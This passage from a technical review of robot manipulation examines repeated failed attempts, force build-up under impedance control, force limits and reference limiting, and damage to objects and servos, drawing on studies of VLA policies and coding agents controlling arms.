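Later attempts can also be better than the first. Wang and colleagues connected two coding agents to a real arm and had each play eight trials in a row of a buzz wire game, in which the player moves a loop along a bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, and it reached the end in the final two. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 35% to 63%, though less steadily. These gains suggest that the agents learned from their mistakes, but each agent played only one series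 of eight trials. The game is also unusually forgiving, because touching the wire ends the trial without harming anything.

### Missing skills and missing information

A stalled policy may be unable to perform the next step, or it may be able to perform it but fail to start. *CoachSI* tested this by changing only the instruction. A typical instruction was to put a croissant in a pan and then turn on the stove to warm it. The researchers replaced it with the first unfinished step, such as turning on the front right burner, and the policies then completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as often.

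Although the ratio sounds large, success rose only from about 3% to about 13%, a gain of 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 17.6). The content of the instruction seems to have caused the gain. On 228 of the stalled states, paraphrasing the original instruction made no clear difference, and an instruction naming the wrong step made the policies less likely to finish the task.

*CoachSI* concludes that the policies had the skill but failed to use it. This must be right for the continuations that the new instruction rescued, because an instruction cannot supply a movement that the policy never learned. It is less certain for the roughly 87% that still failed. The paper points out that the two policies completed 79% and 86% of single-skill tasks, but those tasks began from ordinary starting positions. A stalled arm may be in a position the policy never learned to start from,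 as happened with the SO-101's *place* policy when it did not begin from its home pose.

A second experiment supports the paper's view more strongly. The researchers let a vision-language model choose the next-step instruction throughout each episode, kept the successful runs, and relabelled them with the original task instruction. They then trained OpenWAM on these runs, updating only the part that predicts future camera frames and leaving the part that produces the movements unchanged. Without the vision-language model's help, success rose from 47.4% to 59.3% across 18 tasks in new kitchens, and from 41.7% to 86.7% on a mug-heating task. Training instead on runs where the policy had succeeded without help raised the 18-task average only to 51.9%. Since the movement part had not changed, most of the improvement probably came from choosing the right step.

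Coaching also lowered overall success, from 47.4% to 41.9%, when the researchers kept using the vision-language model to give instructions during testing, without the extra training. The model rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy would have failed alone, but it also redirected episodes that the policy would have completed. This kind of help is therefore more useful when a robot has stalled than when it is working normally.

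Coding agents also seem to keep failing when they lack information. Wang and colleagues took 15 puzzles that GPT-6 Astra had solved with full access to the simulator and failed without it, then restored parts of that access. With camera images alone, it solved 24% of them. Adding the exact positions of the objects raised this by 4 points, adding the shapes of the parts raised it by 13, and adding both raised it by 36, to 60%. An agent that has misjudged a part's shape can retry many times with the same error in its plan. Adding only resets raised the rate by 18 points, but this figure doesn't separate the benefit of experimenting freely from that of returning to an undisturbed scene after a mistake.

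In RoboARCade, one example of success often helped more than further attempts. When Sharma and colleagues let Astra read a successful episode before it started, its average score on a subset of five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, and the number of trials that ran out of steps or time fell from 19 of 50 to 6 of 50. Astra also learned from failures. It had failed all five trials of a gamepad assembly task, but after the researchers had it review those trials and write advice for itself, it solved three of five new trials. After it revised the advice using the new results, it solved five of five. The failed trials evidently contained useful information that Astra had not managed to use during them. The samples are small, but they suggest that reviewing failures may help more than retrying immediately.

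An agent can't use that information if it has no record of its failures. The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) describes a test of this in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the simulated robot benchmark RoboColiseum. GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it could see the history of its actions. Without the history, it succeeded in only two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same placement. Four layouts are too few to estimate a rate, but the repeated placement is the behaviour that Liu and colleagues' proof predicts for a policy whose input does not change after a failure. In another test, the researchers removed feedback on how far each movement had deviated from the command. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7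 to 35.6.

### How time limits hide endless loops

Almost every benchmark stops an episode at a time or step limit and records an unfinished task as a failure. This is sensible for measuring success, but it doesn't distinguish endless loops from other failures. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, each run lasted at most five minutes and ended early if the robot returned to its starting pose or made certain errors, such as knocking over the tube. Until then, the robot could retry any number of times. A robot that repeated one useless insertion for five minutes would get the same score as one that hovered without trying, or one that knocked the tube over in the first ten seconds.

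The score of 0 out of 80 from failed states therefore does not show how many runs were loops. If every run had lasted the full five minutes, the robot would have spent six hours and 40 minutes without succeeding. If most had ended early, it would have wasted little time but might have disturbed many more objects. These outcomes call for different remedies.

A time limit can also make a slow robot look stuck. In RoboARC, most agents had 190 minutes per puzzle. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each solved the puzzle after minute 160 in 11 to 15 of their 270 trials in each condition. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost stopped solving new puzzles by then. More time would probably have produced a few more successes for the first three agents and mostly more failed attempts for Opus, so the best time limit depends on the agent as well as the task.

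RoboARC is unusual in recording how its failed runs ended. Of 2,214 failures, 40% used up the budget, and in another 29% the agent gave up, reporting that time was running out. Many of those runs would presumably have continued without a limit, but the data don't show for how long. To measure loops properly, a benchmark would need to record every attempt, what changed between attempts, and why the episode ended.

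Outside a benchmark, a robot may have no time limit. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a command that runs a trained policy on a robot for a set number of seconds, or indefinitely if the duration is set to zero. With the duration at zero, a policy that fails 40% of its benchmark episodes by running out of time could continue until a person intervenes.

More complete records may become available. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that RoboColosseum, a project separate from the simulated RoboColiseum, is working with Hugging Face to test policies on more than 100 real robots in 140 environments. The partners plan to provide 10,000 hours of testing and publish every run, including the failures. Researchers could use even recordings that stop at a time limit to count the attempts and see whether the robot changed anything between them.

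## Why does a blocked robot push harder, and what can force limits prevent?

A robot arm can press hard on an obstacle even though none of its commands specifies a force. Most learned policies output positions, and a low-level controller drives the arm towards them. The target pose is the position and orientation the controller tries to reach, and the measured pose is where the arm actually is. When an obstacle holds the arm still, the target pose can keep moving, and the controller pushes harder as the gap between the two poses widens.

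Arms that handle contact often use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. Along one direction, the force is

*F* = *K*(*x*ₜ − *x*) − *Dv*

where *x*ₜ is the target position, *x* is the measured position, *v* is the arm's velocity, *K* is the stiffness and *D* is the damping. The damper resists movement, so it adds nothing once the arm is at rest against a wall. That leaves the spring force, which is the stiffness times the gap. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Contact Harness*, describe a system through which a coding agent sends short motion commands to an arm. They summarise the effect as "a position command becomes a force command".

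Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 N/m, so each millimetre between the target and the arm adds 1 N, and the arm has just touched a rigid wall. The policy commands 5 mm forward at every step. If the software adds each step to the last target, the target is 5 mm inside the wall after one step and 50 mm inside after ten. The force rises from 5 N to 50 N, about the weight of a 5 kg object, although every command was the same. If the software instead adds each step to the measured pose, the target is never more than 5 mm ahead of the arm, and the force stays near 5 N however long the policy continues.

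Both conventions are in use. Contact Harness adds each command to the last target that its controller accepted, so it needs a separate force limit. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for training robots by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Its policies command a displacement from the current pose. This convention prevents the gradual build-up, but a single 50 mm command into the wall would still produce 50 N.

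Other policies, including those on the SO-101, output absolute positions. The force then depends on how far the commanded position lies beyond the obstacle, not on the number of steps. If a plug catches on the rim of a socket, 20 mm short of its final position, commanding that final position produces 20 N at the same stiffness.

In *Wrench-ACT*, Hechtl, Blei and colleagues (2026) ran a test that probably shows this effect. They trained policies to draw a line on paper resting on a cardboard box, then raised the box by 2.5 cm. A policy that commanded positions fell from 78% success to 24%, while one that commanded forces fell only from 84% to 76%. The position policy had learned the paper's original height, so its targets were probably too deep. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 25 mm too deep would add 25 N of force, and too much pressure punctures the cardboard.

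Force can build up quickly compared with how often the policy makes decisions. A policy that predicts action chunks executes several movements before it gets a new observation. A coding agent is even slower, and Shan and colleagues note that one of its decisions takes seconds, while contact can change within tens of milliseconds. Anything that prevents the robot from pressing hard between decisions therefore has to be in the controller.

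### Closing grippers and sudden releases

A closing gripper builds up force in the same way. In the simulated gripper that Shan and colleagues used, the controller drives each finger towards its target with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, up to a limit of 70 N. A finger reaches that limit when its target is 3.5 mm inside the object. If a policy commands "fully closed" on a rigid 40 mm cube, each finger's target is 20 mm inside the cube, so both fingers squeeze with the full 70 N. The force limit determines how hard the gripper squeezes unless the policy commands a wider opening.

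The gap also stores energy, like a stretched spring. If the wall gives way after ten steps, as when a stuck drawer comes free or a plug slips off the rim into the socket, the arm accelerates towards a target 50 mm ahead. The stored energy is half the stiffness times the square of the gap, or 1.25 joules. A moving mass of 2 kg would reach about 1.1 m/s without damping, or 0.4 m/s with just enough damping to prevent overshoot.

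A speed limit on commands doesn't prevent this release, because it limits how fast the target moves, and the target is already 50 mm ahead. Contact Harness limits commands to 0.035 m/s on one of its two arms, which is less than a tenth of the damped release speed in this example. The 50 mm gap also delays a retreat. If the policy backs away in 5 mm steps, each added to the last target, the arm keeps pressing on the wall until the tenth step.

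### Do robots push harder from one attempt to the next?

The build-up described so far happens within one attempt. Escalation across attempts, where the robot pushes harder on the second attempt than on the first, has different causes.

One possible cause is that the robot keeps the same target after a failed attempt. If the arm in the example is pressing at 50 N when the first attempt ends, and the next attempt starts from the same target, the first step of the new attempt raises the force to 55 N. Resetting the target to the measured pose between attempts removes this problem.

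A coding agent can also increase the force by changing a number in its program. In *RoboARC*, Wang and colleagues describe a pattern they call "try directly", in which an agent responds to a miss by changing only a step size, a force or a threshold. If the plug is over the rim instead of the hole, an agent that only raises the force will press harder on the rim. An agent that started at 10 N and raised the force by 50% after each miss would pass 50 N on its fifth attempt. RoboARC's puzzles are simulated, so this pattern shows how escalation could start but not what forces it would produce on a real arm.

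Few studies have directly measured whether robots push harder with each successive attempt. This would require logging the peak force of every attempt at the same blocked step. Shan and colleagues instead report the median peak force over a set of trials, which can't show whether later attempts used more force. Policies without memory are more likely to repeat the same push than to push harder.

Contact Harness provides some indirect evidence about coding agents. Under its instructions for inserting a connector, the agent first slides the connector over the surface with a force limit of 10 N, then aligns it with a limit of 20 N, or 25 N for larger plugs. If the connector is still not fully in, the agent grips it further back and pushes 7 cm forward without feedback, under the same limit.

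Shan and colleagues tested a similar procedure on a simulated peg, with ten runs per condition. When the agent could read the forces, it inserted the peg eight times, seven of them during alignment. Without the readings, but with the controller's force limits still in place, it succeeded seven times, always through the final push. The agent apparently couldn't correct the alignment without the readings, so it relied on pushing. Without the controller's limits, nothing would have kept the force of that push within bounds.

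### Keeping the target close to the arm

SERL deals with build-up through reference limiting, which keeps the target within a fixed distance of the measured pose. Luo and colleagues call this distance Δ. Whenever a command would put the target further away, the controller pulls it back to Δ. The force from the spring and damper then cannot exceed

*k*ₚ·Δ + 2·*k*_d·Δ·*f*

where *k*ₚ is the stiffness, *k*_d is the damping and *f* is the number of times per second that the controller runs.

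The first term is the largest possible spring force. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a Δ of 10 mm, it is 10 N. In the wall example, the force reaches 10 N at the second step and doesn't increase over the remaining eight. The limit also makes a sudden release milder, because a gap one fifth as large stores one twenty-fifth of the energy. The damped release speed falls from 0.4 to about 0.08 m/s.

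The second term accounts for the damper, which in SERL responds to how fast the gap changes. The gap can change by at most 2Δ in one controller cycle, from Δ on one side of the arm to Δ on the other. A cycle lasts 1/*f* seconds, so the fastest possible rate is 2Δ*f*. With a damping of 50 N·s/m and a controller running 1,000 times per second, the second term comes to 1,000 N, but only if the gap reverses completely within a millisecond. When the arm rests against a wall and the target is still, the damper adds no force.

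The bound is therefore useful for steady pressing but too loose to describe a collision. It also covers only the force that the controller produces. When a fast arm hits a surface, the surface must absorb the arm's momentum whatever the controller does next.

Limiting the policy's commands instead works badly for delicate parts, as Luo and colleagues explain. The pins of a circuit-board component may tolerate so little force that Δ has to be only micrometres, and a policy restricted to steps that small would take a very long time to reach the board. Reference limiting avoids this delay because the controller applies the limit in every cycle, relative to the arm's current position. SERL's controller runs 100 cycles for each policy command, so with a Δ of 50 micrometres the arm can still travel up to 5 mm per command through free space, but if an obstacle stops the arm, the target stops too.

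A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it would make the arm less accurate. Reference limiting lets the arm stay stiff and still press gently.

The paper's controller logs show the method working on a real arm. When the arm met a hard surface and the policy's target kept moving, the controller held the limited target close to the surface. The limit did not take effect during a fast movement through free space. Policies trained with this controller inserted the circuit-board component in all 100 trials, so the limit was compatible with a precise task. The logs don't measure how much damage the limit prevents.

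Some of the same researchers kept reference limiting in a later system, HIL-SERL, but only for tasks where the robot works in contact with objects (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). For fast movements such as flipping an object in a pan, the policy commands forces directly. Those commands have no target pose, so reference limiting can't restrain them.

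### Policies that sense force

Reference limiting does not change what the policy commands, so a blocked arm may keep pressing at the force limit. A policy that responds to force could back away or try another route.

Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025), in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, measured how much force sensing helps. Their robot reached into a cabinet packed with 25 to 28 objects, pushed its way between them and pulled out a red target with a suction cup. They trained four policies on the same 100 demonstrations, each with a different combination of force inputs, and tested each in 40 new scenes. To choose force thresholds, they drove the tool into a cardboard tea box and a plastic cup until each was substantially damaged. They set the thresholds at 26 N for the total force on the tool and 6 N at any single point on its touch sensors.

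The researchers then counted failures to react, meaning cases where the force passed a threshold and the tool moved less than 5 mm in the next 0.8 seconds. The policy without force sensing had 412 failures, and the policy with both total force and touch had 22. The second policy's success rate was also 80% higher in relative terms. Because the count covers every time step, one long press can contribute many failures, so the number of separate presses was probably much smaller for both policies.

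The comparison also reveals a problem with the training data. During the demonstrations, the operator could see the forces on a display and moved the robot away when they grew too large. A policy without force sensing learns to copy these movements but cannot detect the forces that prompted them. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that it instead links the movements to irrelevant details in the camera image, and so reacts at the wrong times.

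But a policy that receives force readings may not use them well. Lee (2026), in *How Force Enters Matters*, trained a VLA to lift cases of battery cells from a stack with a suction cup. The cells tolerate at most 15 N. The stack is stiff, so each further millimetre the arm moves down adds about 5 N, and the robot's head camera can barely distinguish stack heights that differ by a few millimetres. The robot therefore has to use force to tell when to stop. The policy received the full force reading, and every demonstration showed the arm pressing, stopping and moving back up. Yet in all three attempts on the real robot, the policy was still commanding the arm downwards when a separate safety layer aborted the run.

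Lee changed the force reading while keeping the camera image the same. A reading of 8 N, within the range of the demonstrations, cancelled 36% of the policy's downward movement, but a reading of 12 N cancelled only 28%. The policy had learned to respond to familiar forces, and its response weakened at the higher force, where it needed to be stronger.

Lee's remedy used a few values calculated from readings the policy already received, such as the size of the force and whether the suction cup had sealed. These values scaled and shifted the policy's internal representation of the robot's state, so that a larger force had a larger effect. Lee also removed the raw force reading from the input. With this design, a 12 N reading cancelled 115% of the downward movement, so the policy commanded a retreat. When the raw reading stayed in the input, the trained policy did not use the calculated values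 and the old behaviour remained.

On the real robot, a policy with this design stopped by itself in all nine picks. Its median peak force was 2.5 N, but one pick reached 14.5 N. The direct comparison with the original policy is small, because only three of the nine picks were at the stack height where that policy had failed three times.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from a stronger response to force. The policy that made the nine picks was a separately trained version, and a 12 N reading cancelled only 13% of its downward movement. The robot read its sensors about three times a second, which Lee calculates is too slow to stop in time by reacting to first contact. Lee attributes the success partly to the cautious pressing and retreating that the policy learned from the demonstrations. But the original policy learned from the same demonstrations and never stopped, so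 how the policy received force readings probably mattered too.

### Policies that command force or stiffness

A policy can also command force directly. If it commands 5 N against a wall, the force stays near 5 N for as long as the command lasts, because no gap builds up. In free space, nothing blocks the arm, so it accelerates until the damper's resistance equals the commanded force. With a damping of 100 N·s/m, a 5 N command produces at most 0.05 m/s.

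In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) trained a policy to choose between position and force control in each direction. It learned to use position control while moving a peg to a hole and force control, mainly downward, while searching for the opening. In simulation, a peg counted as broken if the force on it exceeded 10 N. A policy that used only position control broke 1.6% of pegs, and the policy that could choose broke none in 500 trials.

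The choice between control modes also helped when the robot's estimate of the hole's position was poor. In real-arm trials with the largest position errors, success rose from 33% to 68%. Only one peg broke in all the real-arm trials, under position control, so they provide little evidence about breakage.

A low average force can hide damaging peaks. In the ordinary simulated test, the gentler policy averaged 2.7 N, compared with 1.9 N for position control. Brown and colleagues observed that the position-control policy kept making and breaking contact, while the gentler one pressed steadily as it slid the peg towards the hole.

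Hechtl and colleagues trained policies that command only forces, with no target pose. Over five tasks with 50 trials each, these policies succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 40% for policies that commanded positions. The largest gains came on tight or forceful insertions. On an industrial connector that needs a substantial push, success rose from 12% to 80%.

The result depended on how the researchers collected the demonstrations. For the force policies, a person pushed on one arm and a second arm applied the same force. The first arm moved to match the second, so the person could feel what the second arm touched. When Hechtl and colleagues instead calculated forces from position-based demonstrations, average success was only 28.8%. Most existing robot data are position-based, so calculating forces from them may not be enough to train a good force policy.

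Existing VLAs can keep commanding positions if a separate controller adjusts the stiffness. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to choose the stiffness from the camera image, the instruction and the measured forces. A faster loop cuts the stiffness by up to 80% when the force is too high. In the wall example, an 80% cut would reduce the force at a 50 mm gap from 50 N to 10 N. But the gap would remain, so the force would return to 50 N if the stiffness returned to normal before the target moved back.

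Zhang and colleagues tested three VLAs on eight simulated contact tasks. They ended a trial and counted it as a failure if the force exceeded 30 N in three consecutive readings. The VLAs succeeded in 9.86% of trials on average with their usual controllers and 17.29% with adjustable stiffness. The highest success rate on any task was 54% without adjustable stiffness and 76% with it.

These low rates suggest that ordinary benchmark scores include many successes with forces above 30 N. However, the comparison was with published scores, not with the same trials run without the stop rule, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with adjustable stiffness, more than four in five trials failed. According to the paper, the remaining failures came mainly from small misalignments and slips, which are less dangerous than excessive force but could still lead to endless retries.

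### Coding agents with a force limit

Contact Harness gives a coding agent a limit based on measured force. The controller divides each command into small movements and checks the force before each one. If the force along an axis already exceeds a "soft limit" and the next movement would press further in, the controller drops that part of the movement. The arm can still move away from the surface or slide along it. The controller never adds the dropped movement back later, so the target does not run ahead of the arm. If the total force reaches 50 N, the controller aborts the command and cancels any others that the agent has queued.

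Shan and colleagues tested the system with GPT-6 Astra on four simulated contact tasks, running each ten times. It succeeded in 95% of runs, and the median peak force for each task averaged 9.7 N across the four. When they replaced the spring-like control with stiff position control and removed the force limit, that average rose to 28.6 N and success fell to 62.5%. Peg insertion dropped from eight successes in ten to none. The test removed both protections at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

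On a real arm, the agent fully inserted 136 of 150 connectors, covering 15 types. Median peak forces ranged from 15 to 24 N depending on the connector, above the default soft limit of 10 N, because the agent is instructed to raise the limit for alignment.

The limit applies to each axis separately, so 20 N along each of three axes would total about 35 N. It also doesn't restrict rotation, so an agent could still twist a connector against its socket. The agent can change the soft limit, so only the 50 N abort is outside its control.

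### One limit does not suit every task

The thresholds in these studies vary widely, partly because the objects do.

| Study | Force limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer and colleagues | 6 N at one point, 26 N in total | Avoid crushing a tea box or a plastic cup |
| Brown and colleagues | 10 N in simulation, 20 N on a real arm | Define when a fragile peg counts as broken |
| Lee | 15 N | Protect battery cells |
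| Zhang and colleagues | 30 N in three consecutive readings | End a trial as unsafe |
| Shan and colleagues | 10 N at first, 20 to 25 N for alignment, 50 N abort | Allow a firm push but stop a dangerous one |

A force limit low enough to protect one object can make another task impossible. Shan and colleagues designed their simulated peg to resemble a tight connector, so after the first 3 mm it moves only under a force of more than 15 N. A robot with a fixed limit of 10 N would press on the peg until time ran out. But a limit high enough to move the peg would be too high for Lee's battery cells, which can tolerate at most 15 N.

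Raising the limit partway through a task solves this only if the robot does it at the right moment. A firmer push seats a plug that is already in the socket's opening, but if the plug is still on the rim, it only presses harder on the rim. Before raising the limit, the agent in Contact Harness must judge from images and force readings whether the plug is in the opening or on the rim.

Designers can also give the policy a different force limit for each task. He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, trained a policy that receives the allowed force as part of its input. In simulation, it learned to adjust its peg insertion speed to the limit. It completed 85.8% of insertions without exceeding the limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed setting. The controller guarantees that its stiffness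 setting stays within an allowed range but not that the force stays below the limit, so He and Deng present compliance with the force limit as a measured result.

Any threshold also depends on the sensor. Brouwer and colleagues estimated the total force from the arm's joints and could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 3.3 N, while their touch sensors could detect about 0.5 N. Lee found that the force sensor's zero point drifted by about 1 N within a day. A limit close to an object's breaking point needs a margin for these errors.

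The sensor's location also matters. A wrist sensor measures the sum of all contact forces, so one sharp contact can produce the same reading as several mild ones, and forces from opposite sides can cancel out. Brouwer and colleagues used two thresholds for this reason.

### A force limit does not end the attempts

A force limit applies to each moment of contact, so it doesn't limit the number of attempts. An arm with a 10 N limit could press on a connector at 10 N a dozen times without exceeding its limit, so a separate mechanism has to stop the retries.

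An automatic stop at a higher threshold ends the current push, but the robot's software determines what happens next. In Lee's three failed attempts, the safety layer ended each run, but only after the force had reached 15.4 to 18.7 N. If a scheduler had restarted the policy after each stop, as the SO-101's scheduler did after each failed attempt, the robot would probably have pressed the battery cells past their limit repeatedly, even with every stop working as designed.

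A coding agent could also keep retrying a blocked movement. When Contact Harness aborts a command at 50 N, control returns to the agent, which can choose the same movement again. The abort procedure does not count these repeats. In the connector experiments, each trial had a 15-minute time limit.

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, addresses the different problem of protecting people from injury. Its 2011 edition, which a 2025 revision replaced, distinguished emergency stops, which required a manual reset, from protective stops. A safety device could trigger a protective stop automatically, and the robot kept its place in the program so that it could resume work, in some cases without a manual reset. Resuming makes sense once a person who stepped into the robot's workspace has left, but if a jammed plug caused the stop, it will still be jammed when the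 program resumes.

If the controller stops with its target 50 mm inside the wall and restarts with the same target, the arm immediately presses with 50 N again. Moving the target back to the measured pose before restarting removes that force, but the next command may produce it again. The software that restarts the robot therefore needs a record that force caused the stop, so that it can require a different action or a person's approval before the arm moves towards the same obstacle.

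## What do repeated attempts damage, and how do they spoil the scene?

A force limit restricts how hard the robot can push, but the harm from one attempt often remains when the next begins. An egg is still cracked, a motor that heated up while the arm was stuck is still warm, and a cup that the gripper knocked over may now block the way to the object the robot needs.

Testing for such damage on real objects is expensive because a broken object, such as an egg, can't be reused. Most of the evidence on damaged objects therefore comes from simulation. Standard robot simulators treat objects as rigid bodies that cannot break, so researchers have to add rules for damage.

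### A health score for objects

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added such rules to two robot simulators. Each object starts with a health of 100, and so does the robot. At every time step, the software calculates the load on the object from the simulated contact forces and reduces its health by

Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

The threshold is the largest load the object tolerates without damage, and Λ determines how quickly damage builds up when the load exceeds it. Health never recovers, and an object counts as completely damaged when its health reaches zero.

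The load is a weighted sum of the forces along the object's direction of acceleration, as in a knock, and the forces across it, as in a steady squeeze. The weights differ between objects. A paper cup, for example, survives a drop better than a squeeze. The calculation adds forces from opposite sides instead of letting them cancel out. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and spilled liquid, but only in the simulator that tracks temperatures and fluids.

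This invented example uses the model's default settings, a threshold of 30 N and a Λ of 0.1. In each attempt, a robot pushes on a stuck lid with a load of 40 N for 20 time steps. Each step does 0.1 × 10 = 1 point of damage, so each attempt does 20 points and the fifth destroys the lid. At 50 N, each attempt does 40 points and the third destroys it. Only the load above the threshold counts, so a 25% increase in force doubles the damage, while pushing at 29 N does none, even over a thousand attempts.

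Real materials can fail under light loads repeated often enough, as when a plastic clip snaps after years of use. The model omits this effect, which engineers call fatigue, so a robot that keeps pressing just below the threshold gets a perfect score. The model also treats five pushes of 20 steps the same as one push of 100 steps.

Balaji and colleagues set the values for each object by hand. A microwave has a threshold of 100 N and a Λ of 1, so it loses 10 points per time step under a load of 110 N. A wine glass has a threshold of 15 N and a Λ of 100, so a single step at 16 N destroys it. The glass's survival depends on whether any attempt crosses the threshold, not on damage building up over several attempts, and each extra attempt is another chance to cross it.

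### Tasks completed with damage

Balaji and colleagues then tested GR00T on eight household tasks without extra training. A run counted as safe only if the robot completed the task and the model registered no damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
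| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |

Average health over the runs on the microwave door was only 34 out of 100, which suggests more than trivial damage. The safe rate alone can't show this, because one brief contact above a threshold is enough to make a run unsafe. Another VLA, π0, did worse than GR00T on the four tasks in the second simulator. It completed 17.5% of its runs and none safely, whereas GR00T completed 73% of its runs and 18% safely.

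These results measure damage per episode, so they don't show whether the robot damaged the microwave door with its first pull or its tenth. Since the software updates health at every time step, researchers could record how much health an object loses in each attempt and see whether later attempts do more harm. The simulated physics would still make retries look too easy, because a door with zero health opens just like an undamaged one.

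### Training on the damage signal

The same signal can help train safer policies. While people steered the simulated robot to record demonstrations, Balaji and colleagues showed them a live health bar for each object. They also tried removing any recording in which an object's health fell below 95. Each method raised the rate of safe completion on all five tasks tested, with little loss in overall completion. A policy trained on unfiltered recordings made without the health bar wiped a countertop successfully in every run, but only 35% of those runs were safe.

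Reinforcement learning can use the signal as a penalty. A policy trained only to bring a plate to a target on the counter learned to drop it there because that was fastest, and almost none of its runs were safe. With a penalty for damage, more than 80% of runs were safe. The penalty also raised safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf beside bottles and glasses.

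A real Franka arm was then controlled by two of the policies, one trained with recordings filtered for damage and the other on demonstrations recorded without health bars. Each policy made ten attempts at shelving the cereal box and ten at pouring water near a laptop. The policy trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 75% of its trials, for example by toppling a bottle or spilling water on the laptop, compared with 15% for the policy trained with filtered recordings. The policy trained with filtered recordings also completed slightly more trials, 75% against 70%.

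The test had few trials, and both policies received object positions directly instead of finding them in camera images. The researchers counted only visible accidents, so they would have missed hidden damage such as a strained hinge. The test did not examine retries, but a robot that does less harm per attempt can make more attempts before doing the same total harm.

### Do VLAs crush what they grip?

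OopsieVerse gives an object the same damage threshold wherever the robot touches it, although an egg, for example, breaks under different forces when pressed on its side and on its tip. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate threshold for each grasp. After a simulated run, its software uses the object's shape, published data on its material and the points where the fingers touched it to calculate how much force would break or permanently deform the object at those points. It then compares this with the recorded force.

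They tested ten public policies on a simulated WidowX arm and 12 on a simulated Panda arm. The following averages cover the six more fragile of their nine objects: an egg, a cherry tomato, a boiled potato, a strawberry, a paper cup and a small plastic portion cup. On the WidowX, the policies completed the task in 48.3% of runs, but in only 13.5% without damaging the object. On the Panda, they completed it in 12.3% of runs, and in 1.9% without damage.

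Damage depended more on the object than on the policy. On the WidowX, the policies successfully moved the cherry tomato in 73% of runs and almost always kept it intact. They successfully moved the egg in 45% of runs and the potato in 60%, but kept each intact in less than 1% of runs.

The likely cause is that policies learn to use the gripper from training data that often record it only as open or closed. The policies' commands clustered near those two extremes regardless of the object. A command to close fully on an egg makes the fingers squeeze until they reach the controller's limit or the shell breaks.

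Park and colleagues retrained one policy with gripper commands suited to each object. On the six fragile objects, its safe success rate rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but its overall success rate fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. It moved the potato without damage in 58% of runs, up from none, but still never kept an egg or a paper cup intact. It still closed almost fully on a slippery ice cube, so it had not simply learned to grip everything weakly. A robot like this does less harm per grasp but fails more often, so it may need more retries.

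A single damaging grasp spoils a run in this benchmark, so the chance of a spoiled run rises with each new grasp. For example, if each grasp independently has a 90% chance of leaving an object intact, the object has only a 59% chance of surviving five grasps. For the egg and the potato, though, a limit on retries would prevent little damage, because nearly every successful run already included a damaging grasp.

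The benchmark probably misses much of the damage from retries. It scores each grasp separately, so repeated squeezes just below the threshold count as harmless, and it does not count drops or knocks. Its safe-success rates also do not show what happened to objects in failed runs, where robots probably retry most. The thresholds still need testing on a real robot, although the eggshell model predicted breaking loads from published tests to within 8 to 21%.

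### Heat and wear in the robot

Low-cost arms such as the SO-101 use servos, which combine a small motor, gears and a position controller in one unit. *Nori A3* (Li, 2026), a paper from the maker of a low-cost two-armed robot, describes how one common family of servos fails. When an obstacle blocks a joint, the controller adds up the remaining error over time and pushes harder, until the motor draws its high stall current. Because the motor isn't turning, almost all the electrical power becomes heat. Damage begins at about 60 °C, the temperature at which each servo switches itself off.

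The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, so pushing twice as hard produces roughly four times the heat. How long a motor can stall before it overheats depends on its size and cooling. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a legged research robot, reports a test in which a heavy load held the joints still while the motors kept pushing. The smaller motors reached their 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. The SO-101 would make about 37 failed attempts in that time, so a retry loop that kept a motor stalled could plausibly shut it down within an hour.

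A gripper's motor heats up far less when moving without a load than when holding an object. *Performance and tests*, by Source Robotics, the maker of an open-source gripper, describes a gripper that opened and closed every 2.5 seconds for a week with almost no load. Its motor was at 42 °C in a 33 °C room. When the gripper held an object for 24 hours at 300 mA, the motor settled at 62 °C.

Joint travel does not capture this difference. Telrandhe and Sharma recorded 7,690 to 8,326 degrees of joint travel per success, depending on the scheduler's rule, or more than 21 full turns summed across the joints. By that measure, the gripper's week of empty cycles would count as far more wear than its day of holding, although holding made the motor hotter. Recording stalls would also require logging each motor's current and temperature, which many servos already report.

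A user's report casts doubt on Li's claim that the failures are entirely due to heat. In *Feetech STS3215 Gears Stripped*, a post to a robotics club, Pratkanis (2026) describes an SO-101 whose gears stripped whenever a joint stalled at more than 15% of its maximum torque. Limiting the torque to 15% left the arm unable to move. Pratkanis had also burned out three servos. One owner's experience does not show how common the problem is, and Li gives no failure statistics either. But if gears can break this easily, a temperature limit will not protect them, because they may break before the motor gets hot.

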